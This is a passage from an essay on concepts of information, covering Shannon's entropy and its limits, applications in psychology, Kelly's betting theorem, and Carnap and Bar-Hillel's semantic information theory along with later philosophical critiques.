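Polar codes thus provably met Shannon's challenge sixty years after he set it. Combined with extra check digits, they also outperformed turbo and low-density parity-check codes at short and medium block lengths, according to *A Golden Decade of Polar Codes* (2023). Engineers adopted them for 5G mobile networks.

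### Single messages and the cost of computing

Entropy describes a source, and Weaver warned that it applies to the situation as a whole, not to individual messages. One way to score a single message is −log₂ p, where p is its probability, but this doesn't measure any pattern in the message. Ten tosses of a fair coin are as likely to give 1111111111 as 1001011100, so each sequence scores 10 bits, although the first is much easier to describe.

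In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed a measure that applies to single messages. Their measure, the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it (Grünwald and Vitányi, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2008). A very short program can print ten thousand 1s, but the shortest program for a long series of coin tosses is usually about as long as the series.

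No program can compute the new measure for every sequence, and its value depends on the programming language. The difference between languages does not grow with the message, but it can be large relative to the result for a short one. The two theories still give nearly the same results for long messages, since the entropy of a source is roughly the average Kolmogorov complexity of what it produces.

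Neither measure reflects how hard a computation is. Shannon noted that a machine printing the digits of π has zero entropy, because its output involves no chance. In theory, no channel is needed, since the receiver could build a second machine to calculate the digits. He added that this might be impractical, in which case an engineer could treat the digits as random.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this gap matters for machine learning. A pseudorandom generator can stretch a secret number of 128 binary digits into a million digits that appear random. Their entropy is at most 128 bits, yet an observer with realistic computing power who doesn't know the secret number cannot predict them. AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, is a similar puzzle. It used no human games, only the rules and a learning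 procedure, both short to describe, so by either measure it seems to have learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

### How entropy meets Carnap's requirements

Entropy is a very exact measure. Its formula gives one number for any list of probabilities and connects that number with the whole of probability theory. But someone has to supply the probabilities, and Pierce points out that those of English text do not exist in any precise sense. The measure is exact for Shannon's model of a source, but the model only approximates a real writer.

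Shannon's entropy is also fairly simple, though Hartley's earlier measure, the logarithm of the number of possibilities, was simpler. Entropy reduces to Hartley's measure when all the possibilities are equally likely. Hartley had also left out meaning, but Pierce judged that his idea had little success in solving difficult problems. So leaving out meaning was not enough to make the concept fruitful. Shannon added probabilities and noise, and he proved theorems about what engineers could and could not achieve.

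Entropy does best on fruitfulness. Pierce compared the theory to thermodynamics because it separated the possible from the impossible. Ingenious people, he wrote, stopped inventing the equivalent of perpetual-motion machines. He had also hoped to get practical designs by "turning a mathematical crank", but wrote in 1973, twenty years before turbo codes, that on serious problems "the crank refused to budge". Carnap's requirement counts general laws and theorems, so entropy met it in 1948, long before engineers could approach the limits Shannon had proved.

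Entropy does least well on similarity to the everyday concept of information. Like information in the everyday sense, it is zero when the outcome is certain, and for two independent messages it is the sum of their separate entropies. But for a given set of symbols, entropy is highest when they are all equally likely and independent, so a page of random letters has higher entropy than a page of a novel. Finzi and colleagues give the example of randomly shuffling the pixels in a photograph of an animal, which produces an image with high entropy but nothing to learn from.

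Noise on a channel can also raise entropy. If a tenth of a sender's binary digits are 1s, each digit has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If noise then flips 11% of the digits, the entropy of each received digit is 0.70 bits. Weaver called this a "semantic trap", because it sounds as if the noise had added information. Mutual information is closer to the ordinary meaning of "information", because it counts only the part of the received entropy that relates to what was sent. That part is 0.20 bits per digit here, and it would be zero if the received signal were pure noise. But mutual information still doesn't show what the message means. It is also symmetrical, so the received signal contains as much information about the original as the original does about the received signal.

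Redefining entropy so that random letters scored low would bring it closer to the everyday concept of information, but would make the noiseless coding theorem false. Random letters have no patterns that a code could use to shorten them, so sending them uses more of the channel's capacity than any other text of the same length.

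## Keeping the result within its range: Shannon's 1956 warning

Shannon's theorems would be just as true if he had called his measure something else. A Russian translation of his 1948 paper, published in 1953, changed much of its wording. According to Monoskop's *Information theory*, a bibliography of the field's early history, the Soviet editor replaced "information" with "data", removed the words "communication" and "mathematical", and put "entropy" in quotation marks. An engineer could still learn from this version how fast a channel can carry messages, but few people would have expected it to explain what readers learn from a newspaper.

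The broad name that English-speaking readers got made it easy to use "information" for both the length of a signal and what a person learns from it, though none of Shannon's theorems connects the two. At about one bit per character, a 500,000-character novel could be coded in as few as about 500,000 binary digits. It doesn't follow that a reader gets 500,000 bits of information from the book, or learns twice as much from it as from a novel half as long.

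### The fashion of the early 1950s

The theory reached people outside engineering mainly through a book that Shannon and Weaver published in 1949. *Building a Bandwagon*, another chapter of the biography *A Mind at Play*, describes why two men at the University of Illinois arranged it. Wilbur Schramm, who oversaw the university's press, also ran an institute for communications research that needed academic standing. Louis Ridenour, a dean, wanted the university to buy a computer. The book sold 6,000 copies in its first four years. Its title, *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, replaced the "A" in the title of Shannon's paper with "The".

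In December 1953 the business magazine *Fortune* ran a long article on information theory. Its author, Francis Bello, suggested that peace and security might depend more on applications of the theory than on Einstein's famous equation. According to *TMI*, Shannon had read a draft and asked for a more modest opening, because his theory was "not in the same league with relativity and quantum mechanics".

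A bibliography compiled that year already had some 800 entries, but many early writers on the subject had not understood it. Pierce later judged most of the papers published on information theory through 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work. In a 1961 passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Information theory and psychology* (2016), he said he had read a good deal about the theory's use in psychology, and he called much of it "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas". He wrote that the authors presumably hoped the new terms would clarify the old ideas by "a sort of sympathetic magic". One paper of the period observed that birds have to communicate in the presence of noise, and proposed that information theory might suggest new field experiments on birdsong. Mentioning the theory could also help a researcher get funding.

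In December 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the Institute of Radio Engineers' group on information theory, published an editorial called "In Which Fields Do We Graze?" He asked whether members should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics, or concentrate on communication by radio and wire.

### What Shannon argued

Shannon answered in March 1956 with a one-page editorial, "The Bandwagon". He wrote that information theory, a technical tool for communication engineers, had attracted great publicity, and that scientists in many other fields were now using it on their own problems. He thought people had "ballooned" its importance beyond what it had achieved. He warned that its popularity could collapse overnight once they realised that "a few exciting words like information, entropy, redundancy" would not solve all their problems.

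His main argument depends on the difference between mathematical and empirical claims. The core of information theory, he wrote, is "a branch of mathematics, a strictly deductive system". Its theorems therefore hold for anything that satisfies their assumptions. The coding theorems assume, among other things, a source and a channel with definite probabilities, and a sender and receiver who can agree on a code and use long blocks. Mathematics cannot show whether a person, a bird or a market satisfies such assumptions. If people sometimes act like ideal decoders, for example, Shannon wrote that this is "an experimental and not a mathematical fact", and researchers have to test it in a wide variety of situations.

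Shannon concluded that the basic results were "aimed in a very specific direction", which was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics or other social sciences. Applying them elsewhere was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". It required slowly forming hypotheses and testing them by experiment. Still, he expected many of the theory's concepts to prove useful in those fields and found some of the results there "quite promising". He was stricter with his own colleagues, telling them to publish a few first-rate papers instead of many half-finished ones.

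Shannon was objecting to careless borrowing of information theory, and his editorial does not discuss meaning. He could have made the same objection to a geologist who applied the theory to layers of rock, where the question of meaning does not arise.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), replied in June 1956. He wanted information theory to return to "the general statistical concept of communication", and he objected to making the measure of information "the single dominant idea of all". He wanted a broader subject than Shannon did, but he too thought people expected too much of one quantity.

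Pierce scorned the misuse of information theory but did not think it counted against the theory itself. In *Claude E. Shannon*, Noll (2016) quotes Pierce's remark that the theory "is not nonsense just because much nonsense has been written about it".

### Bits in psychology

Some psychologists had already done the kind of experiment Shannon was asking for. In 1952 the British psychologist W. E. Hick had people watch up to ten lamps and press the matching key when one lit up. Their reaction time rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so each doubling added about the same delay.

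Ray Hyman, an American psychologist, ran a more thorough test in 1953. He used up to eight lights, and people called out the name of whichever one came on. He varied their uncertainty in three ways: by changing the number of lights, by making some come on more often than others, and by making each light depend on the one before. In all three cases, the average reaction time rose roughly in a straight line with the number of bits. It was about 0.2 seconds plus 0.15 seconds per bit. A choice between two equally likely lights (1 bit) took about 0.35 seconds, and a choice among eight (3 bits) took about 0.65.

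Varying the probabilities mattered because Hartley's older measure, the logarithm of the number of possibilities, fits the results for equally likely lights just as well. Suppose one person watches four equally likely lights, and another watches five, one of which comes on half the time and the others an eighth of the time each. Both face 2 bits of uncertainty, so on Hyman's line both should take about half a second to react, on average. If only the number of lights counted, the person with five should be slower.

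This was good evidence that bits measured something about people, but it did not show that people receive signals as a telegraph line does. In both experiments, greater uncertainty about the light also meant greater uncertainty about which response to make. Later researchers separated the two in a task where people gave spoken responses to what they saw, and found that uncertainty about the response accounted for most of the effect. Other irregularities appeared. Donald Laming, a British psychologist whose 1968 book explained reaction times by information theory, concluded in 2001 that the idea "does not work".

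*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) was the most famous attempt to use the theory in psychology. George Miller treated a person as a channel and asked how much information about a stimulus got through to the response. In one experiment he reviewed, Irwin Pollack played tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second and asked listeners to identify each by number. With two or three different tones they made no mistakes, but with fourteen they made many. The mutual information between tone and answer rose to about 2.5 bits and then levelled off, so listeners could reliably sort tones into only about six classes.

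The limit was surprisingly stable, and changing the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20 made little difference. Someone who could identify five low tones in one series and five high tones in another could not identify all ten when Pollack combined them. Other researchers had found limits of 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for the saltiness of water and 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line. The average over all the simple scales Miller considered was 2.6 bits. Decibels and grams of salt have no common scale, so nobody could have compared these limits in their original units. The measure was therefore useful here even though no one was designing a code.

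Miller then wondered whether immediate memory also had a fixed capacity in bits. People can repeat about seven decimal digits after hearing them once. Each digit carries 3.3 bits, which makes about 23 bits in all. If that were the limit, people should remember more items when each carries less information, and fewer when each carries more. John Hayes tested this by reading out lists at one item per second:

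| Material | Bits per item | Items recalled if the limit is 23 bits | Items actually recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 1 | 23 | about 9 |
| Decimal digits | 3.3 | 7 | about 7 |
| Words from a list of 1,000 | 10 | 2 or 3 | about 5 |

The five words carry about 50 bits and the nine binary digits only 9, so memory has no fixed limit in bits. Pollack ran a more elaborate version of the experiment and got essentially the same result. Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of *chunks*, the familiar units into which people group what they hear.

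Another psychologist, Sidney Smith, showed how much chunks can hold. He practised grouping binary digits and giving each group a single name, such as 5 for 101. Eventually he could hear about 40 binary digits in a row and repeat them without error. A random string of 40 binary digits has 40 bits of entropy whether or not the listener has practised, so entropy could not explain the improvement, which depended on what Smith had learned to recognise. Miller admitted he could not say exactly what a chunk was, since five words might equally well count as fifteen speech sounds. The chunk was a vaguer concept than the bit, but unlike the bit it fitted the results on memory.

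### Why the approach faded

Miller had noticed psychologists using terms such as "noise" and "channel capacity" in "surprising contexts", but he still expected the theory to contribute a great deal to the study of learning and memory, which it did not do. *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, a 2020 abstract, counts pattern perception and reaction times among the theory's successes in psychology, but adds that such applications declined within a couple of decades.

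The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce attended a weekly seminar on information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1950s. Looking back in 2003, he found little left of the theory in psychology except the word "bit". He thought this was mainly because Shannon's measure treats all possible outcomes as interchangeable. That suits a telegraph engineer, but the tones, words and lights in a psychology experiment resemble each other to different degrees, and the resemblances affect how people respond.

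Suppose two listeners try to identify ten equally likely tones. One can't tell the lowest tone from the second lowest, the third from the fourth, and so on. The other can tell neighbouring tones apart but confuses the first with the sixth, the second with the seventh, and so on. Each listener can narrow a tone down to one of five pairs, so the mutual information is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, for both. The first listener's errors are ordinary and the second's would greatly surprise a psychologist, but mutual information doesn't depend on which tones are confused.

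Luce had evidence that such resemblances matter. In experiments on judging loudness and pitch, he and his colleagues found that people's answers were strongly correlated with the previous tone and answer when successive tones were close together, but that the correlation fell to about zero when the tones were far apart.

He also cited Laming's point that the coding theorem relies on long blocks, while a person in an experiment usually has to answer one stimulus at a time. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect people to reach channel capacity. When Miller found that mutual information levelled off, he had discovered a fact about listeners rather than confirmed a prediction of Shannon's.

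Luce may have been too severe. The stable results on pitch and loudness came from the same disregard for physical units that he criticised. Laming raised more detailed objections but still thought the theory useful for studying a system without knowing how it works inside. Both attitudes are consistent with Shannon's editorial, in which he left the question to experiment.

### Bar-Hillel's complaint

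Luce objected that the theory ignored how stimuli resemble each other. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made a related objection about meaning in *An Examination of Information Theory* (1955), three years after he and Carnap proposed a theory of semantic information. He started with a man who writes "I love you" and wants someone 3,000 miles away to receive the message quickly and cheaply. Rival companies hire engineers to improve the accuracy, speed and cost of the service. The recipient must be able to understand the message if he knows the language, so the engineers need only deliver the right words.

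Bar-Hillel complained that people drew semantic conclusions from this theory although it contained no semantics. The earlier telegraph example shows how that can happen. An eighth of the company's telegrams read "Father died this morning", so each of these scores −log₂ ⅛ = 3 bits. That eighth is the share of customers who send the telegram, not the probability that a particular person's father died that morning, which is far smaller. Suppose the company then offers a discount on birthday greetings, and the share of death notices falls to a sixteenth. The score for a death notice rises to 4 bits, but the family that receives one learns no more than before.

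Experiments alone could not answer this objection. Hyman could test whether reaction times follow bits by measuring both. But the company's telegram counts, however careful, will show only how often customers send each one. Measuring the amount of meaning in a telegram requires another concept, with probabilities that concern the state of the world.

### Kelly's gambler

Shannon's theory could be soundly extended, and John Kelly was already doing so at Bell Laboratories. The laboratories' journal received his manuscript, *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), in March 1956, the month of Shannon's editorial. Kelly pointed out that some engineers had designed radar detectors to maximise mutual information. Shannon's theorem made that quantity important where people could use suitable codes, but an aircraft does not encode its position for a radar operator. Kelly wrote that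 the practice was "unjustified" unless further analysis supported it. He then looked for a situation without coding in which he could prove that mutual information mattered.

He imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games before anyone else knows them. The teams are equally matched, and the gambler can still bet at even odds, so a correct bet wins as much as he staked. But the wire is noisy. Suppose it gives the right result 89% of the time, matching the channel in the previous section, which flips 11% of its digits.

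If the gambler bets everything on each tip, his average wealth over all possible outcomes grows by a factor of 1.78 per bet. But a single wrong tip leaves him with nothing, so that average comes from a small chance of enormous wealth. His chance of still having any money after 20 bets is about 10%.

Suppose instead that he always stakes a fraction f of his money. A win multiplies what he has by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long series he wins about 89% of the bets, so the average number of times his money doubles per bet is:

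G = 0.89 log₂(1 + f) + 0.11 log₂(1 − f)

This is largest when f = 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78. If he starts with $100, he then has $178 after a win and $22 after a loss. Substituting 0.78 for f gives:

G = 1 + 0.89 log₂ 0.89 + 0.11 log₂ 0.11 ≈ 0.5

At about half a doubling per bet, his money typically grows a thousandfold in 20 bets. If he staked only 10% each time, G would be about 0.11.

The best growth rate and the mutual information between the results and the tips have the same formula, so both come to about 0.5. Kelly extended the theorem to bets with more than two outcomes and to odds that don't match the true probabilities. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the wire raises the gambler's best growth rate by exactly the mutual information.

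Kelly made the connection by proving a new theorem about money, not by relying on the word "information". Shannon's coding theorem did not imply any of this. An extension of the theory to another field needs its own support, such as a proof like Kelly's or an experiment like Hyman's, and it holds only as far as that support goes.

The theorem still leaves out what the tips are about. The gambler has to know which signal stands for which team, but swapping the signals would not change his growth rate. Tips that are wrong 89% of the time are worth as much to him as tips that are right 89% of the time, provided he knows the error rate and bets against them.

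Kelly also stated that his result holds only if the gambler can reinvest his winnings and choose how much to stake. He imagined another gambler, whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. This man should stake the whole dollar every time. The noisy wire gives him half as much information as a perfect one would, but he gains 78 cents a week on average, compared with a dollar with the perfect wire, so for him the number of bits doesn't measure what the tips are worth.

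## Keeping meaning in: Bar-Hillel and Carnap's semantic information

Measuring how much a family learns from a telegram requires probabilities about the world rather than counts of telegrams. Carnap and Bar-Hillel built a theory on such probabilities in a 1952 report for the Research Laboratory of Electronics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They dealt only with declarative sentences, and they distinguished what information a sentence carries from how much it carries.

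### A census of three people

Carnap and Bar-Hillel worked with artificial languages far simpler than English. Each language has names for a fixed number of individuals, words for a fixed number of yes-or-no properties, and connectives such as "not", "and" and "or". A speaker can say that person a is young, or that exactly two of three people are young, but not that person a is 170 centimetres tall or is person b's mother. They conceded that their results would have limited value for languages rich enough for science.

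Their running example is a census of a community with three inhabitants, a, b and c. It records only whether each is male or female and whether each is young or old, which makes six yes-or-no facts. A *state-description* is a sentence that specifies all six, such as "a is old and male, b is young and male, and c is old and female". There are 2⁶ = 64 of them, one for each possible state of the community. A language with n individuals and r properties has 2ⁿʳ state-descriptions.

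The *content* of a sentence is the set of states it rules out. "a is female" rules out the 32 states in which a is male. Carnap and Bar-Hillel required that the information in one sentence include the information in another exactly when the first logically implies the second, and content meets this requirement. "a is female and young" implies "a is female", and it rules out the same 32 states plus 16 more. They considered two other definitions that met the requirement, both based on the sentences that a sentence implies. They chose excluded states mainly because this made amounts of information simpler to define, citing Carnap's requirement of simplicity.

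To turn a set of states into a number, they gave each state a positive weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The *logical probability* of a sentence s, written m(s), is the total weight of the states in which s is true. It is meant to be the probability of s before anyone has any evidence. They then defined two measures of how much a sentence says:

cont(s) = 1 − m(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ m(s)

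The value of cont is the total weight of the excluded states. The value of inf is in bits, and each basic fact, such as the sex of one person, counts as one bit. If all 64 states have equal weight, the census gives these results:

| Sentence | States in which it is true | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is male or female | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| a is female or b is male | 48 | 1/4 | 0.415 |
| a is female | 32 | 1/2 | 1 |
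| a is male and young, b is female and young | 4 | 15/16 | 4 |
| Any complete state-description | 1 | 63/64 | 6 |
| a is both male and female | 0 | 1 | infinite |

### Why there are two measures

If two sentences are independent of each other, the amount of information in both together should presumably be the sum of their separate amounts. But sentences can be independent in different ways, as two pairs from the census show:

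| Pair of sentences | cont of each | cont of both | inf of each | inf of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a is male" and "b is young" | 1/2 and 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| "a is male" and "a is female or b is male" | 1/2 and 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 and 0.415 | 2 |

For "a is male" and "b is young", inf adds up and cont does not. Learning a's sex does not change the probability that b is young, so each sentence halves the number of remaining states, from 64 to 32 and then to 16. Each sentence alone rules out 32 states, but both rule out the 16 in which a is female and b is old, so together they rule out 48 states instead of 64.

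The cont values of "a is male" and "a is female or b is male" add up, but their inf values do not. The first sentence rules out 32 states and the second rules out 16 others, those in which a is male and b is female, so together they exclude 48. The second sentence has a higher inf for someone who already knows that a is male. On its own it reduces 64 states to 48, which is 0.415 bits, but after "a is male" it reduces 32 states to 16, which is 1 bit.

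Carnap and Bar-Hillel found both kinds of addition intuitive and proved that no measure could satisfy all the intuitions. On cont, someone who learns one unrelated fact after another gets 1/2 from the first, 1/4 from the second and 1/8 from the third, which seemed wrong to them. On inf, two sentences can carry far more information together than the sum of what each carries alone. They imagined a language with six properties and therefore 64 kinds of individual. One sentence narrows an individual, a, down to 32 kinds, and another narrows it down to a different 32, with only one kind in common. Each sentence carries one bit, but together they carry six because they identify a's kind exactly.

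Bar-Hillel and Carnap concluded that the everyday phrase "amount of information" covers at least two concepts, and they offered cont as a precise version of one and inf as a precise version of another. Carnap had done something similar with "probability" in 1950, when he separated its logical sense from its statistical one.

### What equal weights prevent

Equal weights are the obvious choice, but they have the strange result that observing some people doesn't change the probabilities for the others. Suppose the census-taker has found that a and b are male. This leaves 16 states, and c is male in eight of them, so the probability that c is male is still one half. In a large enough community, it would still be one half after a million men in a row. Carnap and Bar-Hillel wrote that with these weights "experience cannot teach us anything about the future." They kept equal weights for problems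 of pure deduction, where such weights make calculation easy.

For scientific use they required that each observed instance of a property make the next instance more probable. Many measures do this. The one they worked out in detail, called m*, first groups together the states that differ only in which person is which. One young man and two old women form a single group, whoever the young man is. The census has 20 such groups. Each group gets a weight of 1/20, which its members share equally:

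| Type of group | Number of groups | States in each | Weight of each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three people alike | 4 | 1 | 1/20 |
| Two alike and one different | 12 | 3 | 1/60 |
| All three different | 4 | 6 | 1/120 |

Uniform communities therefore start out more probable than mixed ones. The states in which a and b are male now have a total weight of 0.3, and those in which c is male too have a total weight of 0.2. Given that a and b are male, the probability that c is male is 0.2/0.3 = 2/3. Learning that c is male then provides only log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 bits, compared with 1 bit under equal weights, while learning that c is female provides 1.585 bits. This is closer to the ordinary idea that people learn more from a surprise.

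The results now depend on the language as well as the facts. If the census had not asked about age, there would be four groups, with zero, one, two or three males, each with a weight of 1/4. The probability that all three people are male would be 1/4, and the probability that only a and b are male would be 1/12. Given that a and b are male, the probability that c is too would then be 3/4 instead of 2/3, and the news that c is male would carry 0.415 bits. Adding the question about age therefore changes the amount of information about c's sex, even before anyone answers it.

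The choice of measure is open too. Equal weights for states and equal weights for groups both seem fair, but they give different probabilities. Carnap thought m* was simpler than its rivals in a certain sense, but in the same year he published *The Continuum of Inductive Methods*, whose title suggests a continuous range of methods to choose from. An engineer who doubts Shannon's probabilities for English letters can count more letters, but counting doesn't help in the same way with probabilities that are supposed to hold before any evidence.

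Carnap and Bar-Hillel saw the choice of language partly as something people could improve. A New Yorker who calls the weather warm above 75 °F, cold below 40 °F and temperate in between has a useful set of words. If all three are equally common, a weather report carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits on average. In San Francisco, almost every day is temperate by this standard. If 96% of days are temperate and the rest are split equally between warm and cold, the average falls to about 0.28 bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel recommended calling the weather there warm above 60 °F and cold below 50 °F instead. This advice makes sense for weather, but it gives no reason to prefer one starting measure to another.

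### Expected information

Before a result is known, a scientist can still ask how much information to expect from it. Carnap and Bar-Hillel weighted the inf of each possible result by its probability on the existing evidence and added up:

expected inf = −Σ p log₂ p

This is Shannon's formula for entropy, but p here is the degree to which the evidence supports a hypothesis, not the frequency of a message.

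They applied it to an intelligence test. A man called Jones is bright with probability 1/4, average with probability 1/2 and dull with probability 1/4, so a direct measurement, if one were possible, would be expected to give 1.5 bits. Instead he takes a test with high, middle and low scores. The probabilities of each score are:

| If Jones is | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
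| Average | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Dull | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A middle score is equally likely whatever Jones is like, so it leaves the uncertainty at 1.5 bits. A high score shows that he isn't dull and makes bright and average equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. A low score also leaves 1 bit, between average and dull. Half of all scores are middle scores, so the expected remaining uncertainty is 1.25 bits and the test yields 0.25 bits on average. Carnap and Bar-Hillel called the test "a pretty poor one".

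The calculation is the same as for Shannon's mutual information, with Jones's intelligence as the input of a noisy channel and his score as the output. Bar-Hillel and Carnap noticed this parallel. They also described a thermometer reading as a noisy version of the temperature, but doubted it was worth speaking of nature as sending messages.

### Contradictions and the question of truth

A contradiction rules out every state, so it has the highest possible cont, 1, and infinite inf. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, writing that a self-contradictory sentence "asserts too much; it is too informative to be ..." Their sense of information does not require truth, so a false sentence that says a great deal is highly informative.

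The result looks less odd if we imagine receiving 64 reports, each ruling out a different state. After 63 reports, only one state is left and the census is complete. The last report rules out that state too, leaving a contradiction. Measured by cont, it adds 1/64, like every other report, so a contradiction scores only slightly more than a complete description. Measured by inf, the sixty-third report adds one bit and the sixty-fourth adds infinitely many. The problem doesn't affect the expected information from an experiment, because a contradiction can never be the outcome.

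Still, many philosophers have found it unacceptable that "a triangle has four sides" should carry more information than a true statement about the moon. Some proposed giving all contradictions a score of zero, or leaving them out. In *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004), Luciano Floridi rejected the theory's underlying principle and argued that information has to be true, so false information is no more a kind of information than a false policeman is a kind of policeman.

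Floridi scored how informative a sentence is by its distance, ϑ, from the actual situation. The distance runs from −1 for a contradiction, through 0 for an exact and complete truth, to 1 for a logical truth. Informativeness is 1 − ϑ², so contradictions and logical truths both score zero. For a true but incomplete sentence, ϑ is the proportion of possible states in which it holds. For a false description made up of simple claims, ϑ is the negative of the proportion of those claims that are false.

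Suppose "a is male" is true. It holds in 32 of 64 states, so ϑ = 1/2 and its score is 3/4. A complete description with one mistake among its six facts has ϑ = −1/6 and scores 35/36, or 0.97. The mistaken description therefore scores higher than the true sentence, although Floridi doesn't count it as information. He could reply that informativeness and information are different properties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that supports him. If exactly 200 people will attend an event, a caterer would find the false figure of 201 more informative than the true statement that between 100 and 200 will attend. But de Medeiros (2026), in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, argues that this distinction is unstable and can't support everything in Floridi's theory that depends on it.

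De Medeiros also points out that Floridi stipulated the value of −1 for contradictions instead of deriving it, so the theory avoids the paradox by assumption. Floridi's formula gives a score of zero to a description with all six facts wrong, since its ϑ is also −1, even though anyone who knew it was entirely wrong could reverse each statement and recover the whole census. Kelly's gambler could profit from tips that were usually wrong in the same way. And calculating the score requires knowledge of the actual situation, which the person receiving a message usually doesn't have.

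There are separate objections to the claim that information must be true. Björn Lundgren gives the example of two witnesses who contradict each other in court. If only true testimony is information, the jury can't tell which witness has given information until it decides whom to believe. A weather forecast would not become information until the predicted weather arrived. Lundgren also constructs a version of the liar paradox from the sentence "This is not semantic information." If the sentence is true, it meets Floridi's requirements and is information, which makes it false. If it is false, it doesn't meet them and is not information, which makes it true. Lundgren does not think this refutes Floridi outright, but he thinks every way out has a drawback.

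Lundgren would count false sentences and even contradictions as information, while denying that contradictions are informative. This keeps the numbers of the 1952 theory and changes only what people call them. Floridi was also willing to keep cont, as a measure of data. Other philosophers, including Gustavo Cevolani, have explored measuring closeness to the truth instead. This avoids the paradox without excluding false statements, some of which are nearer the truth than others.

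Much of this dispute is about which concept of information to define. Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Information Without Truth* (2010), call information a "mongrel concept" that covers several notions, each needing its own account. Cont can measure how much a sentence commits its speaker to, provided we accept that contradictions get the highest value. To measure how much a message improves a person's picture of the world, we need a different measure that takes truth into account.

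### Logical truths and the ideal receiver

At the other end of the scale, a sentence that is true in every state rules out nothing and scores zero. For Carnap and Bar-Hillel this includes all of mathematics, so "17 × 19 = 323" carries no semantic information, even though many people would have to work it out. A conclusion that follows from premises also adds no information to them, however hard it was to prove.

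Bar-Hillel and Carnap replied that they were describing an "ideal" receiver, who has a perfect memory, knows all of logic and mathematics, and draws every consequence at once. They compared this to the theory of ideal gases, which is important in physics although no real gas is ideal. They agreed that, in another good sense of the word "information", a piece of arithmetic could give some people a lot of it.

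The comparison with gases is only partly convincing. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, and they know the error shrinks at low pressure. The 1952 report contains nothing similar about how far real people fall short of the ideal receiver.

In 1973 the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka asked what the point of logic and mathematics is if reasoning yields no new information. He called this problem the "scandal of deduction". *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) describes his solution. Deduction never increases *depth information*, which was Hintikka's name for Carnap and Bar-Hillel's kind of information. It does increase *surface information*, which people can always calculate, when a proof has to bring new individuals into the argument.

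Hintikka also extended the 1952 theory to languages with relations between individuals, such as "is the mother of", but his solution applies only to certain arguments in those languages. In a language without such relations, like the census's, surface and depth information are always equal, so he did not solve the problem for the languages for which Carnap and Bar-Hillel had devised their theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls his attempt "technically heroic if ultimately unsuccessful".

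D'Agostino and Floridi object that reasoning can be hard even in these simple languages. Someone can check any inference about the census by going through its 64 states, but a census of 100 people with three properties has 2³⁰⁰ states, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Many inferences have shortcuts, but no known method is fast for all of them, and most experts believe none exists.

They therefore grade inferences by how much *virtual information* they need, meaning temporary assumptions that go beyond the premises. If a or b is male, and a is not male, it follows directly that b is male. Now suppose instead that a or b is male, that c is male if a is, and that c is male if b is. It follows that c is male, but the premises don't determine which of a and b is male. The reasoner has to assume something extra, such as that c is female, and see that it leads to a contradiction. Inferences that need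 no such assumptions are easy and, on this view, uninformative. Nesting more assumptions inside one another lets the reasoner draw more conclusions but takes more computation.

This approach supplies some of what the comparison with gases lacked. According to *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013), real reasoners with growing computing power can approximate the ideal agent as closely as desired. But the approach replaces a single measure of information with a series of measures, one for each level of effort.

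### What this theory left out

Carnap and Bar-Hillel included meaning, but they narrowed the concept of information about as severely as Shannon did. They left the sender's intention and the receiver's understanding to a separate subject, pragmatics, so they did not address Weaver's "semantic problem" of whether the receiver interprets a message as the sender meant it. They also left out truth, scientific value and the effort of reasoning, along with questions, commands and every sentence that their small languages could not express.

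Most of the meaning that Bar-Hillel and Carnap kept is absent from the final numbers. A sentence's content, the set of states it excludes, shows what the sentence is about, but "a is female" and "c is old" both have a cont of 1/2 and an inf of one bit. Bar-Hillel and Carnap required the weights to stay the same under a swap of two individuals, two properties, or a property and its opposite. Exchanging "male" and "female" throughout the census would therefore change no score, much as exchanging the meanings of two equally common telegrams changes nothing for Shannon's engineer. Meaning affects cont and inf only by determining which states a sentence excludes and how the contents of different sentences overlap.

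### Comparison with Shannon's measure

That still brings the theory closer than Shannon's to the everyday concept of information. The amount of information in a death notice depends on how probable the death was, given what the family already knew, so a discount on birthday greetings doesn't affect it. Repeating a sentence adds no information, and a more specific sentence never carries less than a vaguer one it implies. Shannon's entropy, by comparison, is higher for random letters than for a novel. Bar-Hillel and Carnap's theory departs from ordinary usage mainly in how it treats contradictions, falsehoods and mathematics.

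The two theories are close to equally exact in principle, since both give a definite number once someone supplies the probabilities. Shannon's is easier to apply in practice, because an engineer can estimate how often symbols occur, while nobody has a complete list of state-descriptions for English or an agreed way to weight them. The basic formulas are about equally simple, though m* is more complicated than weighting all state-descriptions equally.

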